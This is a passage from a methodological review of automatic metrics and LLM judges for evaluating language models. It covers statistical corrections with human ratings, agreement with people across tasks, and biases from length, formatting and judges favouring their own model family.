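Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, even unweighted PPI is more precise than the misclassification correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ reaches the best possible precision for two-valued labels. For longer scales, where the relationship between human ratings and the judge's scores may not be linear, fitting a curve can give a more precise estimate than using a single weight.

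In three of the six combinations, the interval based on uncorrected verdicts missed the true win rate every time, so some remedy was needed. But the standard formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone, gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. This suggests that using judges this weak did not reduce the number of human ratings needed, and that counting the human votes would have worked as well.

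If *s* and *f* depend only on the judge, the misclassification correction saves labelling, because a team can measure them once and reuse them for every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where they also depend on the model being judged. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma. The judge's uncorrected verdicts put Qwen ahead by 13 points, and applying the same error rates to both models increased this false lead to 33 points.

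PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points. Fiedler ran it with two judges and two sizes of human subset, and three of the four confidence intervals excluded the true gap. The four results were not independent, so a single unlucky choice of questions could explain all three misses. Even so, a nominally unbiased method can be far off in any one study, and a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones can do little to help.

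### Conditions for a valid correction

The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the rated subset is random. If people rate only outputs that look difficult, researchers measure the metric's error on difficult outputs and then apply it to all outputs. Using the WMT25 ratings for the correction would raise this problem, since people rated only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. When models respond to the same inputs, people should rate all the models' outputs for each input in the subset. Small random samples tend to miss rare behaviours, which need a different sampling plan.

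The judge must be final before anyone compares it with the human subset. If developers improve its prompt after reading where it disagrees with people, the judge will make fewer errors on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on separate examples and counts even informal adjustments as a violation. Trying several judges on the subset and keeping the one that agrees best with people creates the same problem. If ρ² is below 0.2, the safe choices are to report the human ratings alone or to improve the judge and retest it on other data.

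Human ratings need to be sound because their errors carry over into the corrected estimate. In the notation of the previous section, the estimate approaches the model's average quality plus $c_i$, the raters' average error for that model. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, so correcting an accurate judge with their ratings would have made its results worse. When the subset is small, it is often sensible to spend more on each rating, for instance by hiring experts or averaging two raters.

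The human sample must also be large enough to estimate both the correction and its uncertainty. Arawjo advises at least 30 ratings per model, and evalstats reports no corrected results below 15. A small sample is especially risky when the judge matches every human rating in it, because the formula then adds no uncertainty for the judge's errors. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per model, with the judge's score too high on one and too low on the other by the smallest possible amount.

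Each model needs its own human ratings, since the metric's error on one model may not carry over to the next. At 30 ratings per model, comparing two finished models takes 60, but choosing among 200 training settings would take 6,000. Most teams will therefore continue to use uncorrected scores in daily development and correct only the few comparisons they intend to publish.

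## Does agreement hold across tasks and between models of similar quality?

Anyone who publishes uncorrected metric scores relies on earlier studies in which the metric agreed with people. Those studies cover translation and chat much better than other kinds of text. Two informative studies of summarisation and dialogue date from 2022. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested metrics on news summaries. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto examined metrics that score summaries and dialogue without a reference.

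| Task | Metric | What it compared | Agreement with people | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | GPT-4.1 as judge | Whole systems | 85% of pairs | 2025 | Lavie and colleagues |
| Translation | YiSi-1 | Single passages | 56% of pairs, counting ties | 2025 | Lavie and colleagues |
| Open-ended chat | 21 LLM judges | Pairs of answers | Kappa 0.38 to 0.51 | 2026 | Norman and colleagues |
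| Questions with a correct answer | 21 LLM judges | Pairs of answers | Kappa 0.27 to 0.88 | 2026 | Norman and colleagues |
| Stories | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Single completions | Spearman 0.60 and 0.56 | 2026 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Summarisation | ROUGE | Whole systems | Kendall 0.45 and 0.73 | 2022 | Deutsch and colleagues |
| Dialogue | Metrics without references | Generated replies | May partly reflect length and word overlap | 2022 | Durmus and colleagues |
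| Question answering | ROUGE-L | Single answers | Correlation 0.31 for one system | 2018 | Chaganty and colleagues |

The studies used different statistics, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The 2018 and 2022 results are historical, because developers have since replaced the models they describe.

### Translation

For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings in 14 language pairs that had reference translations. For single passages, they counted a metric as correct on a pair of translations if its scores put the two in the same order as the human ratings, or if both showed a tie.

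| Metric | Type | Right on whole systems | Right on single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 85% | 49% |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 84% | 35% |
| TASER | LLM judge, with reference | 85% | 55% |
| TASER | LLM judge, no reference | 83% | 50% |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 80% | 56% |
| chrF | Character overlap | 78% | 55% |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 77% | 55% |
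| BLEU | Word overlap | 77% | 54% |
| COMET (2022) | Trained, with reference | 70% | 54% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | Trained, no reference | 52% | 48% |
| Control that reads only the translation | Trained | 57% | 49% |
| Control that reads only the source | Trained | 48% | 19% |

LLM judges did best at scoring whole systems, while older reference-based metrics did best at scoring single passages. The best of these older metrics, YiSi-1, compares embeddings as BERTScore does but gives more weight to rare words.

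Ties make the last column hard to interpret. The control that uses only the source gives every translation of a passage the same score, so all its pairs are ties. It was right on 19% of pairs, which must be roughly the share that people rated as equal. A metric that ordered every pair at random would have been right on half of the remaining pairs, or about 40% of the total. YiSi-1 was well above this at 56%, but Claude 4 was below it at 35%, probably because it often gave the same score to two translations that people rated differently.

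Part of the older metrics' advantage on single passages probably comes from having a reference, which GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 didn't have. TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, reached 50% on single passages without a reference and 55% with one, almost level with YiSi-1.

CometKiwi ranked systems little better than chance, and worse than the control that did not use the source text. The test was unusually hard for trained metrics because it had longer passages, deliberately difficult texts and many languages new to WMT. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned to metrics of this kind.

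A reference helps a metric only if it is good. People rated the human reference above every system in five language pairs, but placed it mid-ranking in English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. In those three pairs, the overlap and embedding metrics' system-level agreement with people was 0.14 to 0.16 lower. GPT-4.1's agreement was only 0.03 lower, and several other LLM judges agreed with people more. Eight language pairs are too few to isolate the effect of the reference, but we would expect this pattern from metrics that reward similarity to it.

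This may help to explain a much harsher result from the University of Amsterdam's translation team. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) used WMT25 ratings for only two language pairs, English to Chinese and English to Russian, both with weak references. It concludes that traditional metrics "completely fail" to rank the translations. LLM judges did better when they compared translations two at a time, but even GPT-5.4 had a Kendall correlation of only 0.23 with human ratings. It picked the translation people rated best in 22% of cases, compared with roughly 5% for guessing among about 20 translations.

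Cohere's developers, by contrast, found that LLM judges clearly beat both xCOMET and spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, on single passages too. For *North Small Translate*, they used the company's own human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. On single passages at WMT25, spBLEU beat all 12 general-purpose LLM judges, although the developers present their findings as confirming the WMT25 results. The two evaluations used the same kind of accuracy measure, so the difference probably comes from the texts, the judges or the prompts. A team that needs reliable scores for single passages can't assume that either result will apply to its own texts.

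LLMs do worse when they have to locate errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) had four LLMs mark the errors in WMT25 translations. On every measure, people agreed with each other significantly better than the LLMs agreed with people. In recognising passages with no errors, agreement between people was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between Gemini and people was 0.37, and between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people it was 0.05.

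Cheaper models may already be competitive with the best judges of 2025. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the 2026 metrics findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

### Unfamiliar kinds of translation

Most validation studies in translation use WMT data, and so do the developers of trained metrics. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested metrics on a new subject, using professional-style error marking of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. Metrics trained on human ratings lost much more accuracy than overlap metrics or embedding metrics not trained on ratings.

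Comparing agreement across subjects is difficult because the raters and the translation systems often change too. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), the same people marked errors in the output of the same six systems on news, which was in the metrics' training data, and on two technical subjects, which were not. The dataset has 18,800 annotations in three language pairs.

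The metrics' agreement on single passages reached 0.69, but most of their apparent robustness disappeared once Schmidt and colleagues accounted for how much the annotators varied. On chemistry texts, the metrics reached agreement of 0.78 to 0.83, while people reached 0.96. Agreement of 0.8 would be excellent on a subject where people reach only 0.8, but on chemistry it is well below human agreement. They therefore recommend comparing a metric with human agreement on the same subject, rather than comparing its raw agreement across subjects.

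For some texts, the usual metrics give higher scores to worse output. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) studied subtitles that contain memes. Two models translated them either unaided or with help such as an analysis of the meme. From Russian into English, three trained metrics tended to rank the unaided translations among the best and those made with the meme analysis among the worst, the reverse of the human ranking. The metrics gave higher scores to wording close to the source, but a literal translation often loses the joke. A developer who followed these metrics would have discarded the better method, though the test covers only a narrow kind of text.

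Metrics can also miss total failures, such as the WMT25 translations in the wrong dialect, language or script. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of failures that a metric flags with the share of flagged translations that are failures.

| Translation from English into | Second human rater | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | CometKiwi | Control that reads only the source |
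|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 39% | 58% | 18% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 74% | 55% | 8% |

The Arabic figures look good only because failures were so common there. The control reached 76% without using the translations, so GPT-4.1's 84% is only a small improvement. The test also favored the metrics, because the researchers set each one's alarm threshold at the level that gave the best result.

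### Chat and question answering

Norman and colleagues ran 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges' agreement with experts on which of two chatbot answers was better ranged from a kappa of 0.38 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These values are low compared with the plain agreement rates of 79% to 85%. Chance agreement explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, which the agreement rates exclude but kappa seems to include.

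The original MT-Bench results fit this explanation. When ties count, GPT-4 agrees with people 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third, close to the new results. The judges therefore seem good at picking the answer people prefer, but poor at recognising when people consider two answers tied.

JudgeBench instead tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer, and the judges differed far more on it. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct label 95.6% of the time and Mixtral 8x22B 65.6%, where guessing would give 50%. On MT-Bench, 13 judges had kappas between 0.43 and 0.47, so Llama 3.3 70B's fifth place there meant little. But its 66% agreement on JudgeBench, which put it twentieth, is a serious weakness that its MT-Bench result did not reveal. On the third benchmark, RewardBench, where judges must tell a chosen answer from a rejected one,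 kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one position won about 62% of the time. Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on every run, so this bias would show up when the answers were swapped but not when the test was repeated. After a swap, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs.

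For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, much smaller than studies from 2023 had found. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that length had little effect, because Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and did not control for quality. If the longer answers happened to be slightly worse, a judge that overrated length could still show a correlation near zero.

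Before LLM judges, researchers often scored answers to questions by word overlap, which is a poor test of correctness. If the reference is "about three weeks", the answer "21 days" shares no words with it and scores zero on ROUGE-L. Chaganty and colleagues measured this problem in 2018 on MS MARCO, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. For one system, ROUGE-L correlated at only 0.31 with human judgements of correctness, and 56% of the distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5. A model could easily score higher on such a metric by copying the phrasing of the references, without giving more correct answers.

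### Stories, summaries and dialogue

Stories have many good continuations, so similarity to one reference is an even weaker guide. An LLM judge seemed to do better in Hossain and colleagues' study of 300 story completions rated by people. The judge's correlation with the two raters was highest for narrative consistency, at 0.65 and 0.57, but the raters agreed least with each other on this quality (kappa 0.49). Some of the match could therefore come from obvious cases, such as a completion that contradicts the plot.

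The sample can't show whether the judge ranks models correctly, because it has about 15 completions from each of 20 models and the researchers reported agreement for all the models together.

Their results do show how much the choice of metric can change a ranking. With moderately detailed instructions, the judge's average and the average of five overlap and similarity metrics favour the same model in 89 of 187 pairs (48%), excluding pairs tied on either average. A claim that one model is better than another based on one average would therefore have only about an even chance of holding on the other. People did not rate enough completions to decide which ranking is better.

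Durmus and colleagues found evidence that, for summaries and dialogue, metrics that don't use reference texts may agree with human judgements partly because they track superficial features such as length, word overlap and how predictable the wording is. These features can correlate with quality in one set of systems but not in another, so a metric that depends on them may pass a validation study and then fail on a new model that, for example, writes good short replies.

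### Models of similar quality

A metric can agree with human judgement across a wide range of models but fail to rank models of similar quality correctly. Validation studies usually include both weak and strong systems, which almost any metric can tell apart. But researchers mostly compare a new model with a slightly older one. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers and found an average reported improvement of only 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which scores matching words on a 100-point scale.

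They then tested ROUGE on pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, using human ratings of 100 summaries per system from SummEval (16 systems) and REALSumm (25 systems). On SummEval, ROUGE's Kendall correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.45 over all pairs to 0.08 on these close pairs. On REALSumm, it fell from 0.73 to 0. BERTScore's correlation declined less, from 0.77 over all SummEval pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

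About 24 of the 120 pairs of systems in SummEval differed by no more than 0.5 ROUGE points. A Kendall correlation of 0.08 means ROUGE ranked roughly 13 of these pairs as people did and 11 the opposite way. A typical published improvement in ROUGE was therefore almost no evidence that readers would prefer the new system.

Twenty-four pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the human ranking was uncertain. If people had rated a different random set of 100 documents, the new ranking would have correlated with the old one at only about 0.8 to 0.85, with most of the changes among close systems. This noise lowers the measured agreement, so ROUGE may be somewhat better on close pairs than these figures suggest.

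Scoring more summaries with the metric only partly solves this problem. When Deutsch and colleagues ran the metrics on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people had rated, the random variation in each system's average metric score fell by about 99%, but the human ratings remained just as noisy. They also point out that ROUGE can track progress over several years even if many of the individual improvements are false, because the gaps add up, and those of 5 to 10 points are usually in the right direction.

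Durmus and colleagues found the same weakness in metrics that don't use reference texts. These metrics had high error rates when ranking the leading abstractive summarisation systems of the time, which write new sentences instead of copying from the article. A metric designed to ignore superficial features made fewer errors, which suggests that those features had caused some of the other metrics' errors.

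Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap in translation metric scores has to be before it is likely to be statistically significant, meaning that it probably isn't due to the choice of test passages. They also estimated how large the gap has to be before human ratings are likely to show a significant difference too. The table gives the gap at which each estimated probability reaches 80%.

| Metric | Significant on the metric | Significant in human ratings |
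|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

BLEU's 0.87 is close to the WMT24 estimate of about 0.9 and larger than the half point that many researchers treat as meaningful. But a gap of one or two BLEU points, which would usually pass a significance test, is often too small to show up in human ratings. For CometKiwi, the gap needed to show up in human ratings is ten times the gap needed to pass a significance test. A significance test on metric scores can therefore rule out luck in the choice of passages without showing that people would notice the improvement.

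These thresholds are averages over 14 language pairs and many kinds of system, so they cannot replace a human evaluation. Two systems with a gap below the threshold may still differ in quality, since a human study may also be too small to detect a real difference.

Researchers would need many human ratings of closely matched current models to settle how well today's metrics separate similar models. Deutsch and colleagues suggest asking people to compare such models directly, rather than scoring systems of widely varying quality.

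Suppose a metric picks the better of two close models 60% of the time, and human verdicts on which is better are 95% reliable. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 190 independent pairs of models for an 80% chance of showing that the metric beats guessing. If the models in each pair differ by 0.1 standard deviations, reaching 95% reliability takes about 540 ratings per model, or some 205,000 ratings altogether. The whole WMT 2026 evaluation collected 102,060, an average of about 6,400 per language pair, spread across all its systems. Using each model's ratings in several pairs would reduce the number of ratings needed, but pairs that share a model are not independent, so researchers would then need more than 190 pairs.

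## Why a metric that usually agrees with people can still choose the wrong model

When a metric compares two models, its average error on each of them enters the result. If we take human ratings as the standard and leave chance aside,

$$\underbrace{\bar m_A-\bar m_B}_{\text{measured gap}}=\underbrace{\bar h_A-\bar h_B}_{\text{true gap}}+\underbrace{(b_A-b_B)}_{\text{differential bias}}.$$

Subtracting one model's metric score from another's cancels any error the two scores share, so only the difference between their errors can distort the comparison. Agreement studies usually pool outputs from many models, so they can report excellent agreement with people without measuring that difference.

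Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) collected enough expert ratings in *EuroExec* to calculate this term. Professionals wrote 413 questions about business decisions, and two experts scored each of six models' answers on a rubric from 1 to 5. An LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, filled in the same rubric. Its rankings of the answers agreed with those of individual experts better than the experts agreed with each other (Kendall 0.48 against 0.35). It also put the six models in the same order as the experts did, but the gaps between the models' scores were not the same size as in the experts' ratings.

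| | Experts | LLM judge | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | +0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | −0.32 |
| Gap | 1.10 | 1.82 | +0.72 |

The judge got the order right, but it overrated the best model and underrated the worst, so it overstated the improvement between them by two thirds. A bias of 0.72 in the other direction would reverse 11 of the 15 pairs of models. On 32 questions with expert-written references, BLEU scored Opus 4.8 above Fable 5 by 4.1 to 3.7, while the experts preferred Fable 5 by 4.15 to 3.68.

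### How little an agreement rate guarantees

Dorner and colleagues worked out how large the bias can be when every answer is either right or wrong. As before, let θ be the share of a model's answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's bias for that model is

$$b=f(1-\theta)-(1-s)\theta,$$

the wrong answers it accepts minus the right answers it rejects, both as shares of all answers. These mistakes push the score in opposite directions. The agreement rate, *r*, counts both against the judge, so

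$$1-r=f(1-\theta)+(1-s)\theta.$$

A judge that is correct about a fraction *r* of a model's answers can bias the model's score by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction, if all its mistakes go the same way. The direction can differ between models. Suppose the judge is correct about 85% of each model's answers. Model A is right 80% of the time, but the judge wrongly rejects 15% of its answers, so A scores 65%. Model B is right 60% of the time, but the judge wrongly accepts 15% of its answers, so B scores 75%. The judge puts B ahead by 10 points, although A is better by 20.

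An agreement rate of *r* on both models thus guarantees the correct order only if the true gap is above 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 points when agreement is 85%. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the order at a two-point gap, the judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time on each model.

This is a worst case, and real judges' errors are seldom distributed so badly. Dorner and colleagues tested a more ordinary case by using Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of them correct, as the answer key for ranking the top ten models on MMLU in July 2024. The resulting ranking was "strongly perturbed" but not fully reversed. They also simulated a much less accurate judge, which gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly because its errors did not depend on which model it was marking.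 The way a judge's errors are distributed across models can therefore matter more than how many it makes.

### A better model with a lower score

The complete reversal that Dorner and colleagues proved possible can happen simply because the judge is weaker than the models it marks. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Models A and B also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 10, including the 5 that A gets right. The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches its own.

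| Questions | Judge | Model A | Model B | Marks for A | Marks for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Right | Right | Right | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 80 right | 85 right | 90 right | 95 | 90 |

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that gets a question wrong when the judge does will match the judge's answer and earn a mark. The judge's errors add a net 10 marks to A's score and none to B's. This turns B's true lead of 5 into a deficit of 5, even though the judge marks exactly 80% of each model's answers correctly. B would lose another mark for every further question it learned to answer correctly, and a perfect model would score 80.

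The exact reversal requires the better models to be right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that this roughly holds for classifiers in practice, with a better one mostly keeping a worse one's correct answers and adding more. With four possible answers, as on MMLU, two wrong answers can differ, which weakens the effect. But the situation is most likely to arise when a developer's new model surpasses the available judges, which is also when a claim of improvement is most interesting.

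### Why more outputs and higher agreement can make the error worse

Scoring more outputs reduces the noise in a comparison but not the differential bias, so people become more likely to mistake the bias for a real difference in quality. If two models are equally good and a judge overrates one of them by 0.1 standard deviations, a significance test at the 5% level finds a difference about 11% of the time with 100 outputs per model. With 1,000 outputs per model it finds one 61% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always.

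*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* gives real examples. For 23 pairs of chatbots that voters had clearly separated, the researchers drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts and checked whether at least 95% of the samples favoured the voters' choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were less noisy than people. They passed on 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts, while human votes needed 50 or more on 8 pairs. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed at every sample size on 6 pairs, Opus 5.5 on 8 and GPT-6 Luna on 16. Statistically significant verdicts could still favour the wrong model. Luna reached a significant verdict on 14 pairs but sided with the voters on only 7 of them. The study ran Luna with reasoning turned off, which may explain part of its poor result.

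High agreement can increase the danger in the same way. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good conditions, scored by judges with various built-in biases. A sound test at the 5% level should report a false difference in 5% of such comparisons. On rating scales, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, a higher Cohen's kappa lowered the risk, but about 37% of tests were still false positives at a kappa of 0.81. Arawjo chose demanding biases, so these are not the rates to expect from a typical judge. But they show that an agreement of 0.85 is not enough to justify testing the judge's scores directly. The essay example, where kappa was 0.66, showed the same failure in real data.

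The peak occurs at high agreement because reducing a judge's random error makes any remaining bias easier to detect. Suppose two models are equally good, the test has 100 outputs from each, and the judge overrates one by 0.4 standard deviations of the human ratings. If random error lowers the correlation between the judge's scores and people's to 0.45, the test finds a false difference 24% of the time. Reducing that error until the correlation reaches 0.88 raises the figure to 72%. With a bias this large, the correlation could not exceed 0.99.

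### Length

A feature of the text causes differential bias only if it changes the judge's scores and the two models differ in it. Suppose that putting an answer into a list adds 5 undeserved points. If model A uses lists in 80% of its answers and model B in 20%, A gains an average of (0.8 − 0.2) × 5 = 3 points over B. If two versions of one model write alike, the bias changes their scores by almost the same amount.

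Length is the best-known such feature. A longer answer usually covers more and looks more thorough, so a judge trained on human preferences can learn to reward length itself. AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, was very sensitive to length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues compared the baseline, a version of GPT-4, with itself under different prompts. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose.

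Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice. In simplified notation, if *P* is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to instruction *x* over the baseline's,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta}\Big)+\gamma\,d_x.$$

1. The first term, α, is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
2. In the length term, Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off, so an extremely long answer has little more effect than a very long one.
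3. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, $d_x$, which may affect one model more than another.
4. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

If α and γ are zero and the length term is 0.4 for every instruction, the raw win rate is 60% and the length-controlled rate is 50%, so the model's whole lead came from length. In the GPT-4 experiment, the adjustment narrowed the range of win rates across the concise and verbose versions to 41.9%–51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

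The adjustment has to treat all of the association between length and winning as bias. If a model wins because its longer answers explain more, the regression removes some of a real improvement. It also uses no human ratings, so we can't use it to determine whether the concise version still does worse because of the judge's taste or because it leaves out information that readers would miss.

Current LLM judges don't always reward length either. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalised it when it was added to the better of two answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three families of judge preferred longer answers, while Claude and GPT-4o slightly preferred shorter ones. In Norman and colleagues' study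 of 21 judges, length had almost no correlation with the verdicts. Penalising padding may be reasonable, since padding can make an answer worse. But a team can't assume it knows whether its judge favours longer or shorter answers, and a length adjustment fitted to one judge may be wrong for another.

### Formatting and tone

Presentation influences a judge most when the judge cannot check the content. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that received three passages and wrongly answered that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this careful, fluent answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the mistake once it could read the passages. On a larger set of texts, three judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% at recognising unsupported claims without the source, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it.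 Guessing would score 50%.

A judge without the source text will favour a model whose mistakes are fluent over one whose mistakes are obvious. Giving the judge the source is a good remedy, but adding other material can make its judgements worse. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed most of the precision gained from the article.

Researchers can measure the effect of formatting directly by rewriting answers and checking whether the verdict changes. According to a November 2026 news report, EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that putting answers into a comprehensive list reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases, and changing their length did so in 36.6%. GPT-4o is old, but newer judges have a similar problem. When Lukassen and colleagues gave the five 2026 judges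 questions with definite answers, the judges picked the better of two responses 94% to 98% of the time. Adding padding or an emotional tone lowered this to between 77% and 84%.

The order of the answers affected the 2026 judges less than the two judges from 2024. Swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 of the 2026 judges' verdicts, beyond those that would change if the comparison were repeated in the same order. The figures for the 2024 judges were 37 and 21 in 100. But tone and invented citations affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones.

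Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The judges penalised the citation wherever it appeared, so a validation study that added such citations only to worse answers would have overestimated their ability to identify the better answer.

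GPT-4-Turbo wrote the padding, tones and citations, and no new human raters checked whether the better answer was still better afterwards, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct. The results do show that instructions do little to prevent these biases, since the prompt told every judge to ignore length and order. Researchers can add counts of lists, headings or bold text to a regression like AlpacaEval's, but this corrects only for features they have thought of. Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone can list and correct all of a judge's biases in this way.

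### A judge's own text, and text like it

LLM judges can unintentionally favour their own outputs, or those of related models. Text that resembles a model's own writing has low perplexity, meaning the model gives it a high probability, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research connecting self-preference to perplexity. Shared mistakes are another cause. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, points out that marking an answer partly means answering the question again, so a copy of the same model is more likely to approve it. In the yes-or-no example, A gained ten marks this way, regardless of its style.

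*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* measured the resulting bias for groups of systems. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher each judge scored a company's chatbots than human voters did, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
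| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' systems. Haiku did the opposite, and Luna's strongest preference was for a competitor. These errors changed the ranking. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges placed it fourth. The voters may not always have been right, since larger judges might give more weight to correctness than casual users do, but the voters are the standard for a claim about what users prefer.

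Older judges also favoured models from their own family. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated GPT-4's preference for its own family on MT-Bench at 0.411, which on the usual log-odds scale would give those models a 60% win rate against equally good rivals. The estimate calls for caution because the study's overall correction raised the ability estimates of models from the judge's family, whereas removing favouritism alone should lower them.

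A judge's own answers may be good, so giving them high scores doesn't prove self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten recent judges gave themselves and others. Kimi K2.6 scored itself 1.09 points higher than it scored others, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored itself 0.90 lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

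*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge favours its own answers, which compares how it rates its own wrong answers with how it rates a similarly capable model's wrong answers to the same questions. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept anyone's mistake, and this comparison removes that effect. Only 51% of the examples earlier methods had identified remained significant, although those examples accounted for most of the measured self-preference.

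Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem either, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour "student" models trained on data from the judge or its relatives, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously identified ones. The connection may not be apparent from a model's public name.

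Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide authorship by replacing a few words with synonyms. This reduced judges' preference for their own text, but the preference returned when the researchers removed more of the differences in style, possibly because judges also recognise familiar ideas or reasoning. The method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

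Using several judges helps when their biases differ. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that three different models came first on MT-Bench, depending on which of five judges did the scoring. Qwen tied for first under its own judgement but came last by consensus, so a panel would have corrected this error. However, a panel can't correct errors that all its judges share. All five judges in the table underrated Mistral's and Alibaba's systems, and averaging their scores would still leave both companies' systems rated about 12 points too low.

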